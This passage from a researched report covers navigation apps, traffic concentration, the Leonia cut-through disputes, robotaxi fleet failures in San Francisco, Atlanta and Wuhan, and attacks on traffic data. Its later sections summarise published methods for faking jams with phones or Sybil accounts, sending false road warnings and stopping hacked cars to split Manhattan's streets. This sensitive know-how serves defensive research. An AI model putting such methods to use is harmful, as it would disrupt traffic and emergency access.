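These figures cover only the vehicles that followed the app. The researchers don't report whether trips became faster or slower for the vehicles that kept their old routes, so, as in the highway example, the results don't show the effect on all drivers.

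Some of the people whose real routes served as the baseline were probably already using an app, which would make the savings look smaller. The simulator's trip times also differed from real ones by about 17% outside the peak and 25% during it. Comparing two runs of the same simulator cancels part of this error, but the error is still large compared with the 6.5% saving.

### More app users on fewer roads

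Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, counted all vehicles and varied how many used an app. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, again in SUMO, with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three settings of TomTom. The share of vehicles following an app rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The rest took the fastest route according to faulty estimates, made by multiplying each road's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5.

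As more drivers used an app, they used fewer of the city's roads, and a larger share of emissions came from highways and other major roads, which make up only about 6% of each network.

| City | Fall in the number of road segments used, at full adoption | Emissions on major roads with no app users | Emissions on major roads at full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
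| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

Concentration didn't always make traffic worse. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut total CO₂ emissions by 19 to 22% when everyone used them. In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70 to 80% of drivers used an app. In Rome, the best share was 20 to 70%, depending on the app, and the average cut was only about 3%. High adoption of four of the six services produced more emissions in Rome than using no apps, by up to 9% with Bing Maps.

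The cities differed because the apps moved traffic in Florence to a major road with room for more, but sent it in Rome to roads that were already busy. Cornacchia and colleagues also tested a simple grid of streets. Emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route, as long as all cars had the same origin and destination. They stopped falling when a second stream of cars crossed the first, because the two streams held each other up where their fastest routes met.

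Using several apps didn't help much. The routes that different services recommended for the same trip overlapped by 76% on average, and simulations that mixed the services gave similar results. TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel use against time, followed the same pattern as the others. A route that saves fuel for one car can stop saving fuel when thousands of cars take it.

The random estimates given to drivers without an app affect these results. A driver who thinks a road takes five times as long as it does will make strange detours, which spread traffic over many streets and waste fuel. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues put the average cut in Florence at about 27% in an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*. A saving that large is probably due largely to the simulated drivers' poor choices without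 an app. The researchers found consistent patterns when they repeated the simulations with smaller and larger errors, but few real commuters know their city so poorly.

The app routes were also based on typical traffic for the time of day, so the apps couldn't move some drivers elsewhere when a recommended road filled up, as they would have with live data. Cornacchia and colleagues expect traffic to be more concentrated in reality than in their simulations, because apps and drivers keep adapting to each other. It could equally be less concentrated if live data spreads drivers out once the main roads slow down.

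### How both results can be true

The Salt Lake City study measured app users' savings in the lighter traffic of the pandemic, with only some drivers following the app. Cornacchia and colleagues also found that apps usually cut emissions in light traffic or when few people used them. The benefits shrank or reversed when most drivers followed the same advice on crowded roads. Google's simulation didn't test those conditions.

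Arora, Li and colleagues expected the savings to grow as congestion returned after the pandemic. The results from Rome suggest that this depends on how many people use the app and whether the roads it recommends most have room for more traffic. In a simulation, Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024, *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*) also found that traffic flowed best in a middle range, when 30 to 60% of drivers changed route during the trip.

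In Google's ten-city experiment, traffic improved when the app moved a few drivers away from the most congested segments, so its normal routes had been sending too many drivers there.

### Leonia and cut-through traffic

In the Italian simulations, apps moved traffic from small streets to major roads. Many residents complain that apps do the opposite and send highway traffic past their homes. Both can happen in the same city. On a normal day, the app recommends the major road because it is the fastest route. When that road jams, an app with live data may send drivers around the jam on residential streets. Traffic engineers call vehicles that pass through a neighbourhood without stopping there "cut-through traffic".

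The best-known case is Leonia, a New Jersey town about a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York City. Commuters had used it as a shortcut for decades. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners*, police chief Tom Rowe said that apps such as Waze were now sending thousands of cars a day through the town, and that he had only 18 officers to deal with them. The mayor, Judah Zeigler, told CBS New York that the apps had directed 8,000 additional vehicles onto side streets.

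On 22 January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets to outsiders who had no business in the town, from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. every day. Residents hung a tag in the windscreen to show they were exempt. Drivers who broke the rule risked a $200 fine, but BTPM (2018) reported in May that the police hadn't issued any. Zeigler said the only way to stop the apps from using the streets was to close them. Rowe told the Butler Eagle that Waze had changed its map to reflect the ban.

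Zeigler said that far fewer cars backed up on the town's streets afterwards. But many local business owners complained that the rules were scaring away customers, as WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* reported.

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from a nearby town who drove through Leonia to work, sued the borough over the ban, and the state joined the case. On 30 August 2018, Judge Peter Bariso ruled against Leonia because it had closed the roads without the required permission from the state's Department of Transportation, according to the Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. CBS New York reported that the judge told the town to take down its signs and to notify Waze and the other apps, because the apps still showed the streets as off limits.

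Leonia tried again in September with new ordinances, one of which closed 40 streets for up to nine hours a day. Olohan's *Street fight moves back to court room* describes the new complaints that followed from Rosa and the state. About two years after the first closures, the town won a partial victory when an appeals court found that the transport department hadn't investigated properly before declaring the restrictions invalid (CBS New York, *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets*). The dispute continued in the Superior Court of New Jersey's *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The town eventually lost when a judge struck down three ordinances from 2018 (CBS New York, *Judge Overturns Ordinances Keeping Non-Residents From Using Leonia Streets During Rush Hour*).

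It is hard to say how much of Leonia's traffic the apps caused. The figures come from town officials who were defending the ban, and the town had cut-through traffic before the apps existed. Traffic fell after the closures, but the signs and the threat of a fine may have contributed to the drop, along with the change to the apps. A switchback experiment could separate these effects. If the apps left Leonia's side streets out of their routes on alternate days, with no change to the signs, traffic counts would show how many cars the apps had been sending there.

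### Slowing the streets instead

A town can also change its streets so that apps are less likely to send drivers through them. Kelcie Ralph, an urban planner at Rutgers University, recommended this to Leonia in *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018). She suggested narrowing some streets, making others one-way and installing barriers that force cars to turn, so that waiting in line for the bridge would be quicker than driving through the town.

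Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, calculated which streets Leonia would have to slow to keep Waze from sending highway drivers through the town. They assumed that Waze does so whenever the route through town is faster than staying on the highway. Slowing one street isn't enough if another route is still faster, because the app will switch to it. The town therefore has to make every route through it at least as slow as the highway, and the researchers looked for the way to do this that alters the smallest total length of street. A computer can solve this problem exactly for a town of Leonia's size, which has 251 junctions. The researchers left open whether the town would use speed bumps, stop signs or lower speed limits.

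In their model, driving through Leonia takes 4 minutes, so the app starts sending cars there when highway traffic slows to about 50 km/h. If the town made some of its streets 25% slower, this threshold would fall to about 42 km/h, and if it made them 75% slower, to about 31 km/h. Lieusaint, a larger town in France that has also had trouble with Waze, could lower its threshold from about 26 km/h to 16 km/h.

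Residents use the same streets every day, so the larger the slowdown, the longer their own trips would take. The plan would also fail when highway traffic stops altogether, because any street that still moves would be faster. Kulynych and colleagues add that the diverted cars would probably go through some other town. If that town slowed its streets too, the cars would move on again or stay on the highway, and everyone's local trips would be slower.

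### A road that was open all along

Leonia's streets saved some drivers time, but in September 2026 Google Maps sent drivers in Scotland on a needless detour. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that the app showed the A9, a main road, as closed when it was open, and directed drivers to a single-track country road instead. The traffic paralysed three villages in Perthshire for a weekend, and some residents couldn't get out.

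The mistake did so much damage because one wrong entry reached every user. Vehicles that relied on V2V might have corrected it, since cars driving normally along the A9 would have broadcast their speeds to others nearby. This works only if enough connected vehicles ignore the reported closure and use the road, and if their software gives fresh measurements priority over the map. If the map takes priority, every car in a self-organising fleet could make the same mistake as Google's users.

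### Advice agreed with road authorities

Leonia could influence the apps' routes only by closing its streets. Some European projects have tried to involve road authorities earlier. In the Amsterdam region, SOCRATES 2.0, a consortium of companies and public bodies, set out to test route guidance that improves traffic across the whole network, not only for the driver who requests a route. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes the plan, but the project had no findings when the paper was written.

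The same article discusses a modelling study of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics, which used data from Waze and other sources. The study compared drivers who kept to their usual routes, drivers who took the fastest route for themselves and drivers who took the best routes for everyone. Keeping to the usual routes made trips up to 7% longer than either alternative. Most of the benefit here came from knowing about the traffic, and it is unclear whether coordination would have added anything. The study therefore supports coordinated advice less strongly than the theoretical gap between user equilibrium and system optimum suggests.

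From August 2022, a French decree required navigation apps to show the environmental impact of each trip and to offer a motorway option with a speed 20 km/h lower. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decree a year later at the request of Coyote, a driver-assistance company (Pujol, 2026, *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*). Even if it had stayed in force, the decree would only have given drivers more information about their own trips, without coordinating those trips.

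### The same rules without a server

A self-organising fleet that moved as many cars away from the same 100 segments as Google did should have a similar effect on speeds, because speeds depend on the number of cars on a road, whoever calculated their routes. Each vehicle could apply the rule alone by storing the list of segments and adding a penalty for them when it compares routes. The vehicles wouldn't all turn off at once, because their trips differ and only a few have a close alternative. But somebody would still have to choose the segments using data from the whole city. With a much larger penalty, many more trips would switch together, and the alternative roads could jam. Google changed under 2% of trips, so its results don't show at what point that would begin.

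The concentration of traffic that Cornacchia and colleagues found may apply better to V2V than to today's apps. A car with no reports from distant roads has to use their usual travel times, which is how the app routes in the Italian simulations were chosen. A fleet with few connected vehicles could therefore crowd onto the same major roads, even if each car chose its route independently. Timely reports from the road ahead would help some cars avoid the crowding.

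Central control also makes mistakes and complaints easier to deal with. UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, points out in a policy brief that a few companies now provide driving directions to most people in the United States. When the judge ruled against Leonia, the town's lawyer expected to reopen its streets on the apps by sending those companies a letter with the court order. With a self-organising fleet of private cars, the change would have to reach the map in every vehicle, including those whose owners never install updates.

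## Incidents in driverless taxi fleets

When Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 as closed, drivers who knew better could ignore it, but a robotaxi has no driver to overrule a mistake in its software or in a service it relies on. The fleets in the incidents below weren't self-organising, because each belonged to one operator, but their cars did most of their driving without instructions, as they would in a self-organising fleet.

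### Empty cars on a dead-end street

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, complained about empty Waymo robotaxis. One resident told WSB-TV, a local station, that about 50 had come through between 6 and 7 the previous morning. Someone then put a child-shaped warning sign in the road to keep the cars out, and eight got stuck while trying to turn round.

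Residents' videos support the complaint, but the figure of 50 is one person's estimate. The cars were circling in and out, so the resident may have counted some more than once. A WSB-TV crew that visited around mid-morning saw one Waymo, with someone in the driver's seat.

Waymo replied that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". Carscoops' *Dozens Of Empty Waymo Robotaxis Keep Circling An Atlanta Cul-De-Sac For Hours* points out that the company gave no cause. The only clue is in Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026), where Waymo said it had worked with its "fleet partner" on the problem. The partner's system might have been sending empty cars there to wait, or the cars may have all used the same rule to pick a quiet street and so chosen the same one.

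If the cars chose the street themselves, this was herding, and a digital pheromone could have reduced it. Suppose each car adds 1 unit to a street's mark when it enters, 10% of the mark evaporates each minute, and cars avoid streets with more than 2 units. If a car approached every 72 seconds, about 15 an hour would enter instead of 50. The others would have to wait elsewhere, though, and a neighbour told WSB-TV that the cars were already in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area". If a server sent the cars, V2V messages would have helped only if the cars could refuse the instruction.

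The case of the eight stuck cars is simpler. The first car to reach the sign could have sent the others a warning, by V2V or through Waymo's servers, that the street was blocked. The warning would have had to arrive before they turned into the street.

In September 2023, a group of robotaxis from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving car company, jammed streets near the University of Texas in Austin. Bystanders' videos showed where the cars ended up, but not why they had all gone there. A shared routing fault, heavy local traffic or a cluster of ride requests could each have brought them to the same streets.

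Cautious driving can keep robotaxis stuck when they meet. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a video of three Waymos blocking a residential street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seemed to have stopped because it detected them. V2V messages could at least coordinate which car reverses first.

### A backlog of requests for help

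Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car's software has low confidence that it is safe to go, it can request confirmation from a remote assistant, a person who views the scene from elsewhere. The car waits at the junction until the answer arrives.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave the following account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At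 about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars.

According to the company's blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So the cars could usually handle a dark junction, and the trouble came from the queue of requests for human help.

A queue like this can grow quickly after a small rise in demand. Suppose the assistants can answer 10 requests a minute. At 8 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. At 12 a minute, the backlog grows by two cars every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes 6 minutes to answer. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes. The waiting cars also block traffic, which may make nearby junctions harder to judge and lead to more requests.

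KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Whether that is too few also depends on how many assistants were working that evening and how long each request took. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the city that the company can add assistants as demand rises.

Suspending the service couldn't clear the streets immediately, because trips in progress continued and cars returning to the depot still had to cross dark junctions. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

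Local coordination might have prevented part of the backlog. A car that had just crossed a dark junction could have sent the next one a message that the signal was out and drivers were taking turns. The fleet made over 7,000 successful crossings, so it had plenty of this information to share. But data from an earlier crossing can't show whether a pedestrian is stepping into the road now, so a cautious car might still request help. The roadside computers that several of the simulated systems rely on could have lost power along with the traffic lights.

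As a remedy, Waymo can now centrally mark a region as having a blackout, and Jain said that cars there no longer need to contact an assistant at every dark traffic light. Staff also get an alert when requests for assistance suddenly increase. A self-organising fleet could get the same effect if cars switched to blackout behaviour after receiving several reports of dark signals nearby. In both designs, a wrong report could remove the assistant's check from many cars at once.

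### San Francisco's account

Waymo reported in its filing that 829 cars made 1,593 stoppages that day, an average of nearly two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) and KQED both gave the most often repeated figure, more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is wrong. The Voice of San Francisco correctly noted that some cars must have stopped several times.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which an autonomous vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo argues that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop by hand. It also says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion or another vehicle blocking the way. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

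Someone had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, and SFCTA counted at least 63 in total. Some of these cars were already parked out of the way. Waymo and the San Francisco agencies disagree more about how many cars first responders moved. Waymo knew of two, whereas SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) mentions at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Cases Waymo was unaware of could explain the difference.

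The city's transport agency (SFMTA) describes three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo in the way and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire in Chinatown, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked an additional unit. A dispatcher who called the company was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city had first sent AV companies a message to avoid the area.

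The incident at the substation happened more than two and a half hours before Waymo says the backlog began, so the backlog probably didn't cause it. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine can do harm even when the rest of the fleet is working normally.

Waymo's emergency hotline was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting the locations of stalled cars to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. SFMTA says the mayor also had to text the company during an earlier emergency, in June 2025, after five hotline calls failed to solve the problem.

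At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. Since July, state law has required AV operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. San Francisco also wants operators to draw up emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test them with the city. The fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its cars' software, but the company didn't commit to this at the hearing. With V2V, a fire engine could broadcast such a message to nearby cars itself, even if nobody at the company answered the phone, but the cars would still need to be able to move out of the way.

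### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some were stuck for almost two hours.

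FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger who pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and was told there was a network fault. Another passenger told reporters that the system repeatedly cut off the emergency call and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Police said nobody was injured and gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. This could mean a fault in the cars, on Baidu's servers or in the network between them. On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of an investigation. FintecDaily reported five months later that Baidu still hadn't disclosed what caused the outage or what it had changed.

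*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the news site 凤凰网, gives the most specific explanation. It attributes the stoppage to a loss of communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response, in this case stopping where they were. This fits what the agent told the passenger and why so many cars stopped together, but the column doesn't name a source for it, and it isn't an official finding. The column also reports several rear-end collisions.

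China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles after a Baidu outage, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report that The Star carried in late April (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Three agencies had told cities with robotaxis to review their own programmes. During the halt, companies couldn't add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to other cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Baidu didn't respond to requests for comment.

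*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that robotaxi authorisations were in force again by 23 July. Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in early August, mostly on suburban roads. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires an AV to handle a lost connection safely with its on-board system instead of depending on remote help.

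If the column is right, a fleet that needed no cloud connection would have kept driving. Once the cars had stopped, each could also have used V2V to warn the vehicles behind it, much as Volkswagen's cars already warn of breakdowns. But local coordination wouldn't have prevented a fault in the onboard software.

### Why many cars fail together

Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis has a 0.1% chance of stalling in any hour, independently of the others. On average, one car stalls per hour, and the chance that ten or more stall in the same hour is about one in nine million. Now suppose the cars never stall individually, but all depend on a service that fails in one hour out of 1,000. The average is still one stalled car per hour, but all 1,000 cars stop together about once every six weeks of continuous operation.

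A tow truck can deal with one stalled car an hour, but no city keeps 1,000 tow trucks ready in case 1,000 cars stall at once. The average failure rate of a single car therefore doesn't show how much trouble a fleet could cause.

The cars in San Francisco shared a team of remote assistants and a cautious rule about when to contact them, while those in Wuhan probably shared a connection to Baidu's servers. Robotaxis can also share maps, mobile networks and satellite positioning, and any of these could fail for many vehicles at once. A self-organising fleet would not need a central routing server, but its cars could still share most of these things. As in the experiments where every AI agent ran the same model, testing one vehicle could miss failures that affect many at once.

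When a fault affects many cars at once, the damage it causes depends on the fallback, which is what a car does when it can't continue normally. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of cars stopping on a ring road block it for everyone, including the staff coming to move them. Pulling over or taking the next exit would usually be better, but a car can do this only if its on-board system still works well enough to drive there.

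Pulling over also has limits, because 100 cars trying to reach the same hard shoulder may block one another. V2V could help by letting them divide up the available space, provided the fault hasn't disabled their radios. A company can reduce the risk further by updating a few cars at a time and running different versions in different parts of the fleet. Varying the software wouldn't have helped in San Francisco, where the cars were working as designed and the problem was a shortage of staff.

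A deliberate attack that triggered the fallback could stop a fleet in the same way as an accidental fault.

### Off the freeways

A regulator can also change the routes of a whole fleet at once. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on purpose. The DMV said similar incidents had occurred in May.

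Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five of its freeway markets: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It said the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV's restriction lasts until the company shows it has fixed the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California.

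Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the fleet was now running mainly on local roads and minor state highways. The loss of freeway service affected only some of Waymo's trips. Ten of the 15 metropolitan areas where it operated already had no freeway service, and in the other five, many trips would have stayed on city streets anyway.

None of these accounts measures the effect on local traffic, but it was probably small. Suppose 1,000 robotaxi trips a day move from a freeway to ten parallel streets over 14 hours. Each street then gets about seven more cars an hour. The theory of user equilibrium predicts that some other drivers would also move from the streets to the freeway once it had a little more room. With a fleet 50 times as large, the same ban would add over 350 cars an hour to each street before other drivers adjusted, and residents would notice. Such a ban moves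 traffic from main roads to local streets, the reverse of what Leonia tried to do.

Local coordination might have kept the cars out of the construction zone. Road crews could broadcast the boundaries of a closed area, and the cars could treat them as binding. Warnings between robotaxis would be less reliable, because a car that doesn't recognise that it has entered a closed area can't warn others about it. The three cars may all have failed to recognise the closure, or some may have followed the car in front.

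The ban was easier to enforce because one company controlled the fleet and could withdraw all its cars in a day. In a self-organising fleet of private cars, an order to withdraw would be as hard to spread as a correction to the map.

### Why these reports don't give failure rates

To calculate a failure rate, one needs to count all the failures and all the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Public reports provide neither. These are the main figures for San Francisco:

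| Quantity | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals crossed | over 7,000 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Cars that entered the affected area | 829 | Waymo |
| Manual retrievals | 62 to 64 | Waymo, SFCTA, SFMTA |
| Separate AV incidents reported to the city | 42 | SFMTA |

The 23% ratio of stops (1,593) to successful crossings (7,000) is not the failure rate at dark junctions. Some of the stops happened elsewhere, and a car that waited two minutes may then have crossed successfully and been counted in both figures. About 8% of the 829 cars were retrieved, but some of those were parked safely, and this percentage doesn't measure how long the others blocked the road.

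SFMTA acknowledges that its count of 42 incidents is too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. The agency found six reports for the previous Saturday, but incidents may not have risen sevenfold, because people may be more likely to call about a stationary robotaxi when it is holding up an already jammed street. The figures also leave out human drivers who blocked ambulances or buses that evening, so they can't show whether robotaxis did so more often.

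There is even less evidence from Atlanta and Wuhan. Residents in Atlanta noticed the empty Waymo cars because the cars gathered on one street, and nobody counted the streets where they behaved normally. In Wuhan, even the number of stopped cars is uncertain. The police officer said at least 100, while the column on 凤凰网 estimates 80 to 100.

Companies have better data but treat much of it as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had refused to give the CPUC its stoppage figures in public. Waymo released them three weeks later, but it still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. San Francisco has asked the CPUC to reject such claims and publish the number, duration and location of stoppages. These figures and the distance driven would be enough to calculate how often individual cars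 stall.

The rate of mass failures is harder to estimate because they are so rare. If a fleet has one in its first year, and such failures occur at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

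## Tests of false traffic data and hacked vehicles

Anyone who can send false reports to a fleet that reroutes on shared data can change where its vehicles go. Suppose an attacker reports a jam on one of the two equal roads from the herding example, and the 30% of vehicles that are connected all take the other road. Their trips take 23 minutes instead of 20, while the supposedly jammed road takes only 17. The false report may go uncorrected, because no connected vehicle is on that road to measure its real speed. An attacker could get the same result by adding to the road's digital pheromone.

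A navigation company can check reports on its servers against data from the whole city and each account's history. A V2V network has no central place to do this, so each vehicle has to assess a report using the messages it has received. Central checks can also fail, and the best-known demonstrations of faked traffic fooled two of the largest navigation apps.

### Phones in a handcart

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert released a video of a handcart carrying 99 smartphones through Berlin. The phones sent their positions to Google, and Google Maps showed a jam on streets that were almost empty.

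According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the false jam didn't appear if the cart stopped moving or if a car drove past at normal speed, so the trick worked only on a street with hardly any traffic. Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) mentions that someone later repeated it with as few as 20 phones.

It is unclear whether any drivers changed their route. In *This man created traffic jams on Google Maps*, Weckert told Vice that his "subjective feeling" was that the cart had changed the traffic, but he gave no vehicle counts.

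### Virtual cars in Waze

An attacker can send false traffic data without using real phones. For *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) wrote software that imitated phones running Waze. Security researchers call such fake identities Sybils. The team ran its traffic tests on empty roads, mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped if a real Waze user came near.

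One slow virtual car was enough to make Waze show a jam when no other users were nearby. When fast and slow cars shared a road, Waze gave extra weight to the speed of the larger group, so an attacker with enough virtual cars could outweigh the data from real drivers. In the largest test, a single server simulated 1,000 cars driving slowly along a Texas highway. The jam appeared on the map after five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the hour-long test.

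Waze also rerouted a user when a false jam made the original route look slower. The experiments couldn't show the effect on real traffic because the researchers had deliberately kept real drivers out of them. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (Ka and Ukkusuri, 2026) cites an estimate from a 2025 study by Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos. In that study, fake users who made up 3% of all users lengthened the average trip by about 20%.

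Wang and colleagues proposed a defence based on physical encounters between cars. Phones in nearby cars would occasionally confirm over short-range Wi-Fi that they were close, and Waze's server would build a network of these encounters. Virtual cars can't physically encounter real ones, so they would be linked to real users only through phones that the attacker carried around.

The researchers simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 virtual cars. When the attacker used one real phone, the method rated a virtual car as more suspicious than a real user in over 98% of random comparisons. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones on the road to make the method no better than chance. The method wouldn't necessarily have caught Weckert, whose phones really were on the street. It also needs a server that holds the whole network of encounters, and a self-organising fleet has no such server.

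### False warnings and lost trust

An attacker can also bypass the navigation system and send false warnings straight to drivers. Waniek, Raman and colleagues showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident and asked them to rate how likely they were to avoid the road, from 0 to 10 (*Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, 2021). Of those asked, 89% answered 6 or higher.

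The researchers then simulated a day of traffic in Chicago, with over 5 million trips. Drivers received false warnings to avoid ten stretches of road, chosen because they lay on many of the shortest paths through the city. When 25% of drivers obeyed, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer. When 75% obeyed, the number rose to 29,300, which is under 0.6% of all trips.

The effect on trip times depended on which roads were chosen. With half of drivers obeying, 9.3% of drivers had longer trips and 7.3% had shorter ones. When Waniek and colleagues picked the ten roads at random, both figures were about 5.5%. They proved that finding the most damaging set of roads is computationally intractable, but this offers little protection because their simple method needed only a street map.

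The simulated drivers took the shortest route by distance and didn't react to jams. This probably exaggerates the delays, because connected vehicles would detect a jam on the detour and could spread out. But if all the vehicles ran software that accepted the warning, they would all follow it at first.

Ka and Ukkusuri modelled users who can lose trust. In their simulation of the Sioux Falls network, an attacker made every route through ten central roads look faster than it was, for 50 days. Each group of users compared the promised travel times with the real ones, and relied less on the guidance when the average error exceeded 6 minutes. The table shows how much total travel time rose:

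| Promised time compared with real time | If trust stays the same | If trust can fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter | +6.2% | +6.0% |
| 70% shorter | +31.6% | +2.8% |
| 100% shorter | +65.3% | +5.6% |

When users could lose trust in the advice, the smallest lie did the most harm because they never noticed it. After the largest lie, trust took about 77 days to recover, although traffic returned to normal at once. If a real accident happened during that time, accurate advice would have less effect than usual.

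Connected AVs made the network more vulnerable because the model assumes that they rely on guidance more than people do. When the guidance understated travel times by 70% and trust was held constant, total travel time rose by 29% with no connected AVs and by 66.5% when every vehicle was one. The trust settings are illustrative and don't come from field data.

A vehicle in a self-organising fleet could keep a similar score by comparing V2V reports with its own travel times. But Ka and Ukkusuri's attacker drew users onto the roads it lied about, where they found out the truth. A false report of a jam would keep vehicles off the road, so they could not check the report against their own travel times.

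### Disabled cars in Manhattan

An attacker who hacks into vehicles could stop them instead of misleading them. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many cars would have to stop at once to split Manhattan's streets into disconnected pieces.

They started with a single road. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if they are less than 14 metres apart along the road, because no other car can weave between them. On a two-lane road 1 km long, two cars at random positions are this close with a probability of about 2.8%. With 6 stopped cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is

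1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁶ ≈ 64%

For a road with ℓ lanes and length L, with ρ stopped cars per kilometre of lane and s = 14 metres, the general formula is

P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L) · (2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((L·ρ)^ℓ)

Adding a third lane makes a blockage much less likely. With 6 stopped cars per lane, the formula gives a 15% chance of blocking a three-lane road of the same length.

Vivek and colleagues applied this formula to every street on a map of Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate parts, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. This density equals about 10% of the cars the streets can hold, or 30% of the cars in moderately busy traffic. Each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10% of the cars registered in New York State. The researchers estimated that an attack stopping all of one such carmaker's cars at rush hour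 would have an over 40% chance of splitting the street network, rising to over 95% if it stopped the cars of two.

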